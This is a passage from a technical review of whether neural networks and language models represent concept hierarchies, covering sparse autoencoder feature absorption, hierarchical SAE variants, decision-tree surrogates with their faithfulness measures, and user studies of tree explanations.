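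Gemma might still use a direction that arose from word counts. But the word rows are a poor place to look for a step from parent to child, because the model multiplies all of them by the same embedding in parallel, as the flat classifier does. Any such step would have to be in the layers below. Park and colleagues say their whitening method doesn't work there, and Nava and Wyart found a much weaker match in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model. However, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used linear maps to identify a concept's parent from internal layers in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*.

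## Hierarchies among sparse autoencoder features

A model might compute "animal" as a step toward "dog", but each layer where this could happen produces only a list of unlabeled numbers, called activations. Many researchers assume that a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations, and fits in more concepts than there are numbers by letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler network that tries to recover these directions, and the ones it finds are called features. Researchers don't have to supply the concepts in advance, so a hierarchy among the features can include groupings that WordNet lacks.

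### How the features arise

An SAE rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe two steps. An encoder computes a strength for every feature, and a decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those strengths:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

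Here x is the list of activations, f holds the strengths, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. ReLU leaves any feature with a negative strength inactive. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many features are active at once. TopK autoencoders replace this penalty by keeping only the k strongest features for each input. In both cases, people name the features after training, usually by looking at the inputs on which each one is strongest.

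### Why a parent feature stops firing

The penalty causes trouble when one concept implies another. Take a direction a for "animal" and a perpendicular direction d for whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, both of length 1. A dog then produces the activations a + d, and any other animal produces a. The sensible solution has an animal feature and a dog feature, and both fire on dogs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved that there is a cheaper one, which mixes the two directions by an amount δ between 0 and 1:

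- The animal feature has encoder a − δd and decoder a.
- The dog feature has encoder d and decoder d + δa.

On a dog, the animal feature has strength (a − δd) · (a + d) = 1 − δ, and the dog feature has strength 1. The decoder adds (1 − δ)a to d + δa and gets a + d, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The penalty, however, falls as δ rises. If 10% of inputs are dogs and 20% are other animals, the averages are:

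| δ | Animal feature on other animals | Animal feature on dogs | Dog feature on dogs | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40λ |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35λ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30λ |

At δ = 1, the "animal" feature means "animal, except dogs". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the dog feature takes over the animal feature's role on dogs.

The penalty falls by less in practice, because training usually holds every decoder direction at length 1. Without that constraint, longer directions would allow weaker strengths and shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction. With its direction held at length 1, the dog feature needs a strength of 1.41 at δ = 1, so the total strength on a dog falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. A TopK autoencoder doesn't penalize strengths, but full absorption frees one of the k places for another feature.

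Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in real models. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it didn't fire on "short", although the model could name the word's first letter. A feature specific to "short" fired instead. Its direction overlapped with "starts with S" about a fifth as much as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off badly hurt the model's ability to name the letter, but had little effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction. So the model was still using the parent feature's information on "short", and only the autoencoder's description had a gap.

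Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, and it was more common in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at once. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases where the parent feature still fires weakly.

### From firing patterns to a graph

Most autoencoders produce an unordered list of features, so researchers have to work out the hierarchy afterwards. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao et al., 2026) does this by measuring how often one feature is active when another is. Suppose a "tennis racket" feature fires on four pictures, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a "tennis" feature fires on the first three. The racket feature's strengths add up to 10, and 9 of that comes from pictures where "tennis" also fires, so the weighted probability of "tennis" given "tennis racket" is 0.9. The probability of "tennis racket" given "tennis" may be much lower,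 because "tennis" also fires on courts and serves. If 0.9 reaches a chosen threshold, "tennis" becomes a parent of "tennis racket" in the graph.

Wittenmayer and colleagues argue that finding relations in the data, rather than imposing a taxonomy, avoids a mismatch with the representations the model uses. But features can fire together without being hierarchically related. Cows often stand in fields, so a graph could make "field" the parent of "cow". To reduce such errors, Wittenmayer and colleagues compare features on small patches of a picture instead of the whole. *Tree SAE* (2026) also requires that the parent's and child's directions both help reconstruct the child concept.

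Absorption causes the opposite error. If the animal feature never fires on dogs, the probability of "animal" given "dog" is 0, and the graph has no link between them. The graph can miss a relation because the relation always holds, since full absorption preserves accuracy only in that case.

### Autoencoders with a built-in order

One remedy is to make general features useful on their own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) does this by training nested sets of features. In its main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the input without the rest, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Suppose the smallest set contains the animal feature but not the dog feature. Given a dog, that set reconstructs (1 − δ)a, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Full absorption therefore raises the error from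 1 to 2, which can easily outweigh the reduction in the sparsity penalty. Slight absorption can still lower the total loss, because δ² is tiny when δ is small. With λ = 0.2, the best δ is about 0.1.

On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 features active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a comparable ordinary SAE. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well, explaining 70% of their variance compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

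In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) build the hierarchy into the autoencoder. Their H-SAE gives each high-level feature its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that feature is active and contributes a single child feature. The design follows Park and colleagues' geometric account, in which a child's vector is its parent's plus a refinement. On Gemma-2-2B, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE and showed less absorption. One parent feature fired on text about marriage, and its children fired on divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The researchers rely mainly on examples like this one to argue that such hierarchies are meaningful.

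### Seven requirements and six autoencoders

Examples of good feature groups don't show how common such groups are, and each method came with its own tests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets out seven requirements for a hierarchy of SAE features, each with a score that needs no human labels.

| Requirement | Score |
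|---|---|
| A feature stands for one understandable concept | Average similarity of the pictures on which it fires, weighted by strength |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the children's strongest pictures |
| A child's presence implies its parent's | How often the parent is active when the child is |
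| A parent is at least as strong as its child | How often this holds when both are active |
| A parent usually appears in a specific form | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and children strengthen together | Rank correlation between the parent's strength and that of its strongest child, when any child is active |

They checked the scores for meaning on ImageNet's own hierarchy. The child was more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. A shuffled hierarchy would probably also do well on the first measure, because pictures of cats and cars together are more varied than pictures of cats alone, so sibling similarity is the better test of whether a group makes sense.

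Grandien and colleagues trained six types of autoencoder on activations from three models:

- CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions.
- DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone.
- Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images.

The study compared six types of SAE, including H-SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE, which was the baseline. Two others were Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested sets of features, as in Bussmann and colleagues' design, and one with nested sparsity levels. The second, from *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), has to reconstruct the input from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. EWG-SAE divides the features into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. MP-SAE, from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), picks features one at a time, choosing each to reconstruct the part of the input that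 the earlier ones missed.

H-SAE has a fixed hierarchy. For every other type, they built a graph with Wittenmayer and colleagues' method and a threshold of 0.9, then removed very small groups, features with very many children, and links that merely skipped a generation. These results are for CLIP, averaged over three training runs, with about 6,140 features in each autoencoder.

| Autoencoder | Features in the graph | Parents | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or below |
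|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sets | 1,012 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The ordinary TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its features fitted into the graph, children were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were clearly related. Its weakness was in how the features fired. Parents were often weaker than their children, their strengths didn't rise and fall together consistently, and a parent often fired without any child. (The score for children implying parents says little here, because the 0.9 threshold had already selected for it.)

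EWG-SAE was no better than the baseline. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sets fired more consistently, but most of its features were so broad that their specificity scores were about what random pictures would give. Nested sparsity worked best overall, and only this version had many features below the second level. Even in this version, specificity clearly increased only between the first two levels. Around 1,700 of its features overlapped with their closest sibling on more than half of the pictures where either fired, so some of the extra depth may be near-duplicates. MP-SAE's graph was empty, probably because once one feature has explained part of the input, similar features have little left to explain.

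H-SAE's features fired consistently by design, but they were about as specific as random ones, and children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent fired on scenes of nature and pollution, while its children had no recognisable theme. These results are much worse than Muchane and colleagues' examples suggest, but the two studies used quite different versions of H-SAE. Grandien and colleagues tested one with 361 high-level features on image models, while Muchane and colleagues' examples came from versions with about 8,000 or 16,000 high-level features, applied to text. The new scores do at least show that requiring a child to fire with its parent doesn't make the child's concept a kind of the parent's.

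### Soft absorption

In the worked example, δ = 0.5 left the animal feature active on dogs at half strength. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in contrast to the hard form, in which the parent switches off. Soft absorption can make the parent feature weaken as the child feature strengthens. Suppose the dog component varies, so that the activations are a + s·d. The dog feature then has strength s and the animal feature 1 − 0.5s. As s rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the animal feature falls from 0.75 to 0.25, although the animal component of the activations stays at 1.

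For every type of autoencoder with a graph, the correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive on average but negative in many groups. The Matryoshka SAEs reduced hard absorption but did not remove soft absorption. Chanin and colleagues had already seen partial absorption in toy models, where small variations in the parent's strength were enough to cause it.

A weak parent isn't always a fault, however. Grandien and colleagues point out that a model may be more certain that a picture contains an egg than that the egg came from a chicken, so they judge the scores over whole datasets. Soft absorption matters most to someone who uses a feature's strength to measure how much of a concept is present in the model, because the "animal" feature would read too low on dogs.

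### Swimming pools and billiards

In the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP, Grandien and colleagues labelled one parent feature "pool". Its children were features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards feature split into two more. Swimming pools and billiard tables look quite different and would be far apart in WordNet, but captions use the same word for both. Grandien and colleagues attribute the group to CLIP's training on captions.

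Like the link between "robin" and "stage", the group looks like a mistake but may accurately describe the model, here CLIP's embeddings. Another group, for birds, included angels, presumably because of their wings. It also contained chickens, with roosters, hens and eggs below them, which most people would find sensible. But the method also produces bad groups. A feature automatically labeled "asheville" fired mainly on birds against an open sky, and its children included moons and plants. A graph alone doesn't make clear whether an odd group reflects the model or just things that appear together in photographs.

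### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be divided further. Researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find them. The team moved features between SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Adding some of the larger SAEs' features improved the smaller SAEs, so the smaller ones had been incomplete. Other features were mostly more specialised versions of those the smaller SAEs already had.

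The features of larger SAEs weren't basic units either. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and it often broke them into recognisable parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in those directions.

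Their example of coloured shapes shows why an SAE's size affects the hierarchy. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would fire on a blue square. A larger one could have nine features, one for each combination, and only one would fire. The larger SAE would have a feature for "blue square" but no longer have one for "blue", even though both SAEs describe the same network.

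The penalty can also determine which levels appear. *HiPACE* (Zhang, 2026) considers k related concepts that are active together, such as apple, banana and pear, and a penalty of λ for each active feature. With a separate feature for each concept, the total loss is λk. With one shared "fruit" feature, it is λ + α²k, if each missing detail adds α² to the error. The shared feature gives the lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1), which is 0.375 for three fruits and α = 0.5. A penalty of 0.3 should therefore produce a feature for each fruit, and a penalty of 0.4 should produce only the "fruit" feature.

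Grandien and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. The depth of "CLIP's hierarchy" ranged from two levels to nearly six depending on the autoencoder, while each type of autoencoder had much the same strengths and weaknesses on all three models. They conclude that the difficulties come mainly from how people train SAEs. The size of each graph also varied little between training runs, but this doesn't show that the same features had the same parents each time. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs.

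Some of a hierarchy's content does seem to come from the model or its training data. The "pool" group is hard to explain without the captions CLIP was trained on. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that features in Gemma-2-2B that fire in the same passages tend to have similar directions, far more than chance would produce. The clearest division separated code and mathematics from ordinary English. So a broad grouping that appears across many SAEs is reasonable evidence about a model's representations, while the number of levels and a feature's exact parent are mostly evidence about the SAE.

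*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats any set of inputs that activates a feature as a concept. On this view, a feature that fires on every word starting with S except "short" is complete and only fails to match an English description. This is a fair reason to be cautious about judging features by human labels. But in Chanin and colleagues' experiment, the model used the same "starts with S" direction on "short" too, so the English description was closer than the feature's activations to what the model did.

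### Firing together and computing together

None of the seven scores involves changing the model, so a hierarchy could do well on all of them even if the model never used the parent to compute the child. For example, in the flat network with four classes, clear photographs of cats and dogs both give 1 for fur and 1 for paws, and differ only in the sign of the face number. An SAE trained on the network's embeddings could have one feature for fur and paws together, one for a short face and one for a long muzzle. The first would fire at strength 1.41 on every cat and dog, always alongside one of the other two at strength 1. The graph would then have "animal" above "cat" and "dog", even though the network has no animal score.

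Even when the model uses both concepts, the fact that their features fire together doesn't show which it computes first. "Starts with S" is the parent of "short" because every instance of "short" starts with S. But in Chanin and colleagues' task, the model receives the word and must work out its first letter, so if it computes one concept from the other, it computes the parent from the child. Finding the order requires interventions, and most existing interventions on SAE hierarchies test something simpler. For example, Zhang found that adding the direction shared by a family of concepts to a model's activations raised the parent category's scores, while adding random directions did not.

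## Running a tree in place of the network

The substitution claim is the easiest of the four to test. Anyone with both the tree and the network can run them on the same pictures and count how often their answers differ. If they differ often, the tree can't be an accurate account of how the network reaches its answers. Wan and colleagues designed neural-backed decision trees as classifiers for practical use, but one of their control experiments comes close to this test.

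### A tree built from the last layer

The method replaces the network's last layer in four steps.

1. Scale each class's row of weights to length 1 and group the rows by agglomerative clustering.
2. Give each parent node the average of the weights of all the classes beneath it.
3. Score each node the way the network scores a class.
4. At each parent, use the softmax to turn the children's scores into probabilities.

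Hard traversal follows only the most probable child at each node. Soft traversal multiplies the probabilities along the path to every class and outputs the class with the highest product.

Averaging the weights and then multiplying gives the same number as averaging the scores. A parent's score is therefore the average of the network's ordinary scores for the classes beneath it, and Wan and colleagues' program computes it that way. The network first produces all its class scores as usual, so the score for "animal" comes after the scores for "cat" and "dog".

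Suppose the scores are 4 for cat, 0 for dog, and 3 each for car and plane. The flat network picks cat. The animals average 2 and the vehicles average 3, so hard traversal takes the vehicle branch and ends in a tie between car and plane. Soft traversal gives the animal branch a probability of e²/(e² + e³) = 0.27. Cat gets nearly all of that, but car and plane get about 0.37 each.

| | cat | dog | car | plane |
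|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability, flat network | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Probability, soft traversal | 0.26 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Dog's low score has again lowered the animal average, so both kinds of traversal fail to choose cat. If each parent's score were instead the logarithm of the sum of its children's exponentiated scores, animals would get 4.02 and vehicles 3.69. Soft traversal would then reproduce the network's probabilities exactly, on this or any other tree, by the factorisation argument. Any difference between soft traversal and the network therefore comes from the averaging.

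Averaging also means that stronger evidence for dog can make cat the top prediction. If dog's score rises from 0 to 1, soft traversal now ranks cat first, with a probability of 0.36 against 0.31 each for car and plane. In the flat network, the same change slightly lowers cat's probability, from 0.57 to 0.56.

Averaging loses the least information when siblings have similar scores, which is more likely when their weights are similar. The accuracy of an induced tree therefore depends heavily on how well the clustering grouped similar weights, so it is partly another test of the geometry claim.

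### Accuracy before and after tree training

In 2020, Wan and colleagues tried their trees on ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network. These are the percentages of pictures it classified correctly. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

| | Network | Tree, hard | Tree, soft | Tree, soft, after tree training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.97 | 94.32 | 94.38 | 94.82 |
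| CIFAR-100 | 75.92 | 57.63 | 61.93 | 77.09 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.13 | 39.57 | 45.51 | 64.23 |

The two middle columns come from networks with ordinary training. The tree hardly changed the accuracy with ten classes, but soft traversal lost 14 points with 100 classes and nearly 19 with 200. Soft traversal keeps all the branches open, yet it recovered only a few of the points that hard traversal lost. An ordinary ResNet-18 clearly doesn't classify CIFAR-100 by this procedure.

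The better results in the last column come from a different network. Wan and colleagues added a second term to the training loss, the cross-entropy of the tree's probabilities, and increased its weight during training. Where they could, they retrained the network from scratch. The extra term affects the weights in every layer, and the network's ordinary output changed too. Without the tree, the retrained network scored 76.96% on CIFAR-100 and 66.55% on TinyImageNet, both higher than before.

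To judge how well the tree replaces the retrained network, we should compare its accuracy with that of the retrained network's ordinary output. On CIFAR-100 the two are nearly equal. On TinyImageNet the tree's 64.23% matches the network before retraining but is 2.3 points below the retrained network, so running the network as a tree still reduced accuracy.

The choice of tree mattered less than the training. A network trained with the WordNet tree reached 74.08% on CIFAR-100, 3 points below the one trained with the induced tree but 12 points above the induced tree without tree training. Wan and colleagues conclude that the induced tree is the better one for classifying pictures, which is reasonable. But if a network can learn to work with either tree, its success with one is weak evidence that it was using that tree beforehand. (A shuffled hierarchy would show how far this flexibility goes.)

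The method can still produce an accurate classifier that works as a tree. On ImageNet, a tree-trained EfficientNet scored 76.60%, compared with 77.23% for the original network and about 61% for the best earlier methods based on decision trees.

### Thirteen vision-language models

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, tested trees on models they hadn't retrained. The 13 models, nine of them versions of CLIP, put pictures and texts into a shared embedding space. Such a model can classify a picture directly by choosing the class whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

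The researchers made the class embeddings from example pictures, written descriptions, or both. They clustered these embeddings by cosine similarity, gave each parent the average of its children's embeddings, and named the parents after the closest WordNet entries. They used hard traversal, moving to the child with the closest embedding at each node. Following Wan and colleagues, they measured faithfulness by dividing the tree's accuracy by the accuracy of direct classification.

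The figures below are averages over all the models and all three kinds of class embedding. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

| | Classes | Deepest path | Direct accuracy (%) | Tree accuracy (%) | Faithfulness ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 6 | 87 | 82 | 94 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 21 | 63 | 35 | 55 |
| CUB | 200 | 25 | 49 | 22 | 37 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 51 | 68 | 18 | 26 |

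Longer paths give traversal more chances to go wrong. If a path has ten decisions and each is independently right 90% of the time, only 35% of pictures reach the right class. Many wrong turns came early. On ImageNet, Schwalbe and colleagues found that traversal followed an average of 39% of the correct path before any wrong turn. Traversal followed the whole path for 18% of pictures, so for the rest it must have left the path about a quarter of the way down on average.

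One attempted remedy is to stop at a parent when none of its children is similar enough to the picture, so an uncertain traversal might end at "vehicle" instead of "boat". On the larger collections, this brought the output closer to the last correct node. A parent category may well be a more sensible answer than a wrong class, but the model itself would not give it, since direct classification always names a class.

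The trees' performance depended heavily on the source of the class embeddings. Trees made from pictures had an average ratio of 63, those made from text 39, and those made from both 57. The text-based trees did worst on ImageNet, where they classified 3% of pictures correctly, compared with 63% for direct classification with text embeddings.

Text-based trees agreed slightly better with human ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. Schwalbe and colleagues used three ontologies (SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago) and scored each link in a tree by whether the ontology has a short path from the parent to the child. Text-based trees scored 0.015 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

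The picture-based and text-based trees for the same model had little in common. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, as a fraction of the edits needed to delete the first and build the second from scratch. The average for each model was between 0.56 and 0.65, so the trees were no more alike than pairs of large random trees, which scored roughly 0.5. A model may therefore have no single hierarchy. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. CLIP's text embeddings become hierarchical during training, while its picture embeddings are roughly hierarchical before training and become more so.

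### Do plausible trees have to be less faithful?

Across 156 combinations of model, image dataset and type of class embedding, the faithfulness ratio correlated negatively with agreement with the ontologies (−0.63 for SUMO, −0.61 for Yago and −0.18 for OpenCyc). Schwalbe and colleagues see a trade-off between telling classes apart and arranging them as people would.

These correlations mix four very different collections, though, and differences between collections can produce a negative correlation even if faithfulness and plausibility don't conflict within any one of them. CIFAR-10 had the highest ratios and low agreement with Yago, about 0.71. CUB had much lower ratios, and its trees scored around 0.87 against Yago. All of CUB's classes are birds, so even an arbitrary tree may fit an ontology that draws few distinctions among birds. The CUB trees made from both pictures and text got a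 perfect score against OpenCyc.

Within collections, the pattern is mixed. On ImageNet, text-based trees were less faithful than picture-based ones but agreed better with Yago, as the trade-off predicts. On CIFAR-100, trees made from both text and pictures beat picture-based trees on both measures, with a ratio of 66 against 61 and a Yago score of 0.75 against 0.71. The results show that a tree can look sensible and classify badly, but they don't show that making a tree more sensible generally makes it less faithful.

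The researchers' attempt to change the hierarchy is better evidence of a conflict. They trained a small extra network to shift a model's embeddings so that the tree built from them would match one taken from SUMO. For one version of CLIP, this removed about a quarter of the mismatch, but direct accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.8% to 84.2%. Part of that drop may come from how they shifted the embeddings. The new tree, like the one after tree training, describes the altered model rather than the original.

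### What a ratio of accuracies leaves out

The faithfulness ratio compares two totals, so it doesn't show whether the tree and the model agree on individual pictures. If direct classification is right for 80 pictures out of 100 and the tree is right for 60, the ratio is 75%. But the tree's 60 could include all 20 pictures that direct classification got wrong, and then the tree would reproduce only 40 of the 80 correct answers.

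The ratio can exceed 100%, and by this measure Wan and colleagues' retrained tree is 102% faithful to the original CIFAR-100 network. A tree also scores higher when it corrects the network's mistakes, but if the network mistakes a wolf for a husky, a faithful tree has to make the same mistake.

In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) give counts for individual pictures. They tested three older chat models that accept images: GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and Llama 3.2 11B. Each model classified pictures twice, once by choosing directly from a list of classes and once by answering questions from a tree, where each answer determined the next question. A language model wrote the trees and people refined them. The two columns below are calculated from the three models' combined counts.

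| Pictures | Ratio of accuracies | Share of correct direct answers that the tree also got right |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 74% | 62% |
| Handwritten digits | 29% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 66% |
| Everyday objects | 53% | 46% |

The ratio also counts pictures that only the tree got right, so it is never below the share of the model's correct answers that the tree reproduced. For ImageNet, where the ratio was 26%, that share was at most about a quarter.

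Every model was more accurate on every collection when it answered directly than when it used the tree. With GPT-4o, the tree lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 76.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.5% to 34.6% on the digits. So when the models answer directly, they either don't silently work through the tree's questions or do so more reliably.

That doesn't prove the models use no hierarchy. Mesabah and colleagues point out that the two methods also differ in their prompts, in the number of calls to the model and in whether the model sees the list of classes. Some tree answers failed only because the program couldn't parse them, although correcting for this raised the tree's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by just 4 points. The questions could also be hard. GPT-4o answered them correctly 88% of the time when it had the class name but no picture, and 79% when it had only the picture.

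A ratio of scores can also understate how closely one model imitates another. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a straight-line formula to the network's predictions. The formula accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions, but only 67% of the variation in the real costs, compared with 87% for the network. Dividing 67% by 87% gives 77%, well below the 92% that measures how closely the formula matches the network.

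### Matching answers, different reasons

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), most surrogates only have to agree with the original on a finite set of cases, although some methods require the same output for every possible input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a surrogate that agrees with the original on a test set can differ from it on unfamiliar inputs.

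Researchers trained small language models to close nested brackets of 20 types, then simplified part of the models' internal calculation. One simplification reduced certain lists of 32 numbers to as few as 4. Another replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. On familiar bracket patterns, the four-number version gave almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the four-number version often gave different answers. The researchers changed only one part of the model, whereas a tree of labels replaces the whole last step and adds parent scores that the network never computed.

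Even complete agreement wouldn't settle the mechanism claim, as the two four-class networks showed. The same problem comes up when researchers study an open language model to learn about a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. They measured how strongly each model favoured "yes", then removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change.

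For a typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the corresponding figure for the effects of removing sentences was only 45%. So models that agreed on the answer often depended on different parts of the text. Some of the 72% arose because both models got the answer right, and in those cases the gap could reverse. Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives each part of a text. These were very similar across the open models but barely helped predict which sentences affected the answer.

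### Uses for an imperfect tree

Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their trees and the models, but reply that imperfect surrogates are still useful and are a common way to discover what a model has learned and find cases worth testing. For example, a tree might group "man" and "woman" by hair instead of under "person", which would be a reason to check the model for bias.

This is a good defence if someone runs the test. Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, illustrate the problem with frog, cat, dog and horse, which a model could group by biology or by the usual backgrounds of their photographs. Wan and colleagues investigate such cases by guessing what a node means, collecting pictures of classes the network has never seen, and checking which branch each picture takes. At a node that seemed to separate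 animals from vehicles, between 80% and 95% of new animals and vehicles took the correct branch. But a tree also sent 88% of seashore pictures towards vehicles on blue backgrounds, mostly to "ship", although the pictures contained no ships. The "vehicle" branch was therefore partly responding to water.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) offers a philosophical defence of surrogates, based on the view that a scientific theory only has to fit everything observed so far, without describing the hidden causes. A surrogate would have to reproduce all the model's recorded outputs, without any claim to show the model's true reasoning. This aim is coherent but stricter than the usual one, because it allows no errors on the recorded cases, and the ImageNet trees fall far short of it.

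Running a tree in place of the network at least tests the tree, because it can reach a different answer from the network's. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (Yang and Wang, 2024), the network predicts the class first, and the method then finds a path through a tree of attributes for that class, such as a dog's wet nose or floppy ears. A language model writes the tree, and the researchers prune and extend it according to how the network's embeddings of training pictures match its nodes. The tree therefore uses information from the network, but its path always starts from the network's answer, so we can't detect a bad tree by checking whether it reaches a different one.

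### What people do with the trees

Wan and colleagues also tested whether the trees help people. Following earlier work, they counted a model as interpretable if a person can tell when it has made a sizable mistake. In one survey, people saw explanations for three pictures and had to find the one the model had misclassified. Some saw the tree's path and its probabilities, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)", without the final choice. Others saw class probabilities and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output.

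People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the trees and in 87 with saliency maps. Guessing would find about 200, so people did only somewhat better than chance with the trees, and most of the difference between the two methods comes from how badly people did with saliency maps. The result may understate how much the trees help, because about 37% of the trees' errors happened at the last step, which people couldn't see.

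A second survey used pictures so blurred that people working alone got 27% right. They then saw two different predictions for each picture, one from the tree with its path and one from the original network with a saliency map. Each model was right for 30% of the pictures. People sided with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues present this as an improvement in trust, but the tree's accuracy didn't justify the extra trust, because it was no higher than the network's on these pictures.

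People got 42.5% of answers right, which would be hard to achieve if their choices between the two predictions were no better than chance, so they weren't following the predictions blindly. The totals don't show whether the tree's path helped them choose.

The third survey is more worrying, because the tree's path may have persuaded people most when its prediction was wrong. Participants saw pictures on which the tree and the network made the same prediction, and said which explanation they would trust. Of the 374 people who preferred one of the two, 66% chose the tree. When the shared prediction was wrong, 74% did.

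Other experiments also found that explanations can make people less critical. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which the definition of interpretability comes from, reports experiments with 3,800 participants. People were better at predicting a simple model's output when they could see its workings, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. *HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including one that uses a tree, and found that people given an explanation generally believed the prediction. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), clinical experts relied far too heavily on advice that came with explanations in words. A path such as "Animal, Mammal, Cat" might have a similar effect.

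Explanations can also make people less likely to rely on wrong advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), this happened when the explanation made the mistake obvious, for instance by highlighting where the AI's route crossed a wall. A tree makes some mistakes equally obvious, since anyone can see that a cat isn't a vehicle. But a person who catches such a mistake may have found an error that the original network didn't make, as when scores of 4, 0, 3 and 3 lead the tree to take the wrong turn towards vehicles.

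## Training a model to follow a hierarchy

When Wan and colleagues trained a network to work with their trees, the trees became much better replacements for it. Whether a network trained with a hierarchy also decides by that hierarchy depends on which parts of the network the training constrains, and many methods constrain only the output.

### Losses that contain a tree

Bertinetto and colleagues tried two ways of putting a hierarchy into the training loss. One is a weighted cross-entropy that gives a choice at depth h in the hierarchy the weight e^(−αh), so confusing an animal with a vehicle increases the loss more than confusing a cat with a dog.

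The other method replaces the usual training target, a probability of 1 for the correct class, with a soft label that gives some of that probability to related classes. Each class gets a share proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the height of its closest common ancestor with the correct class, as a fraction of the tree's height. In the tree that pairs cat with dog and car with plane, a picture of a cat has d = 0 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 1 for car and plane. With β = 4, the target is 0.85 for cat, 0.12 for dog and 0.02 each for car and plane.

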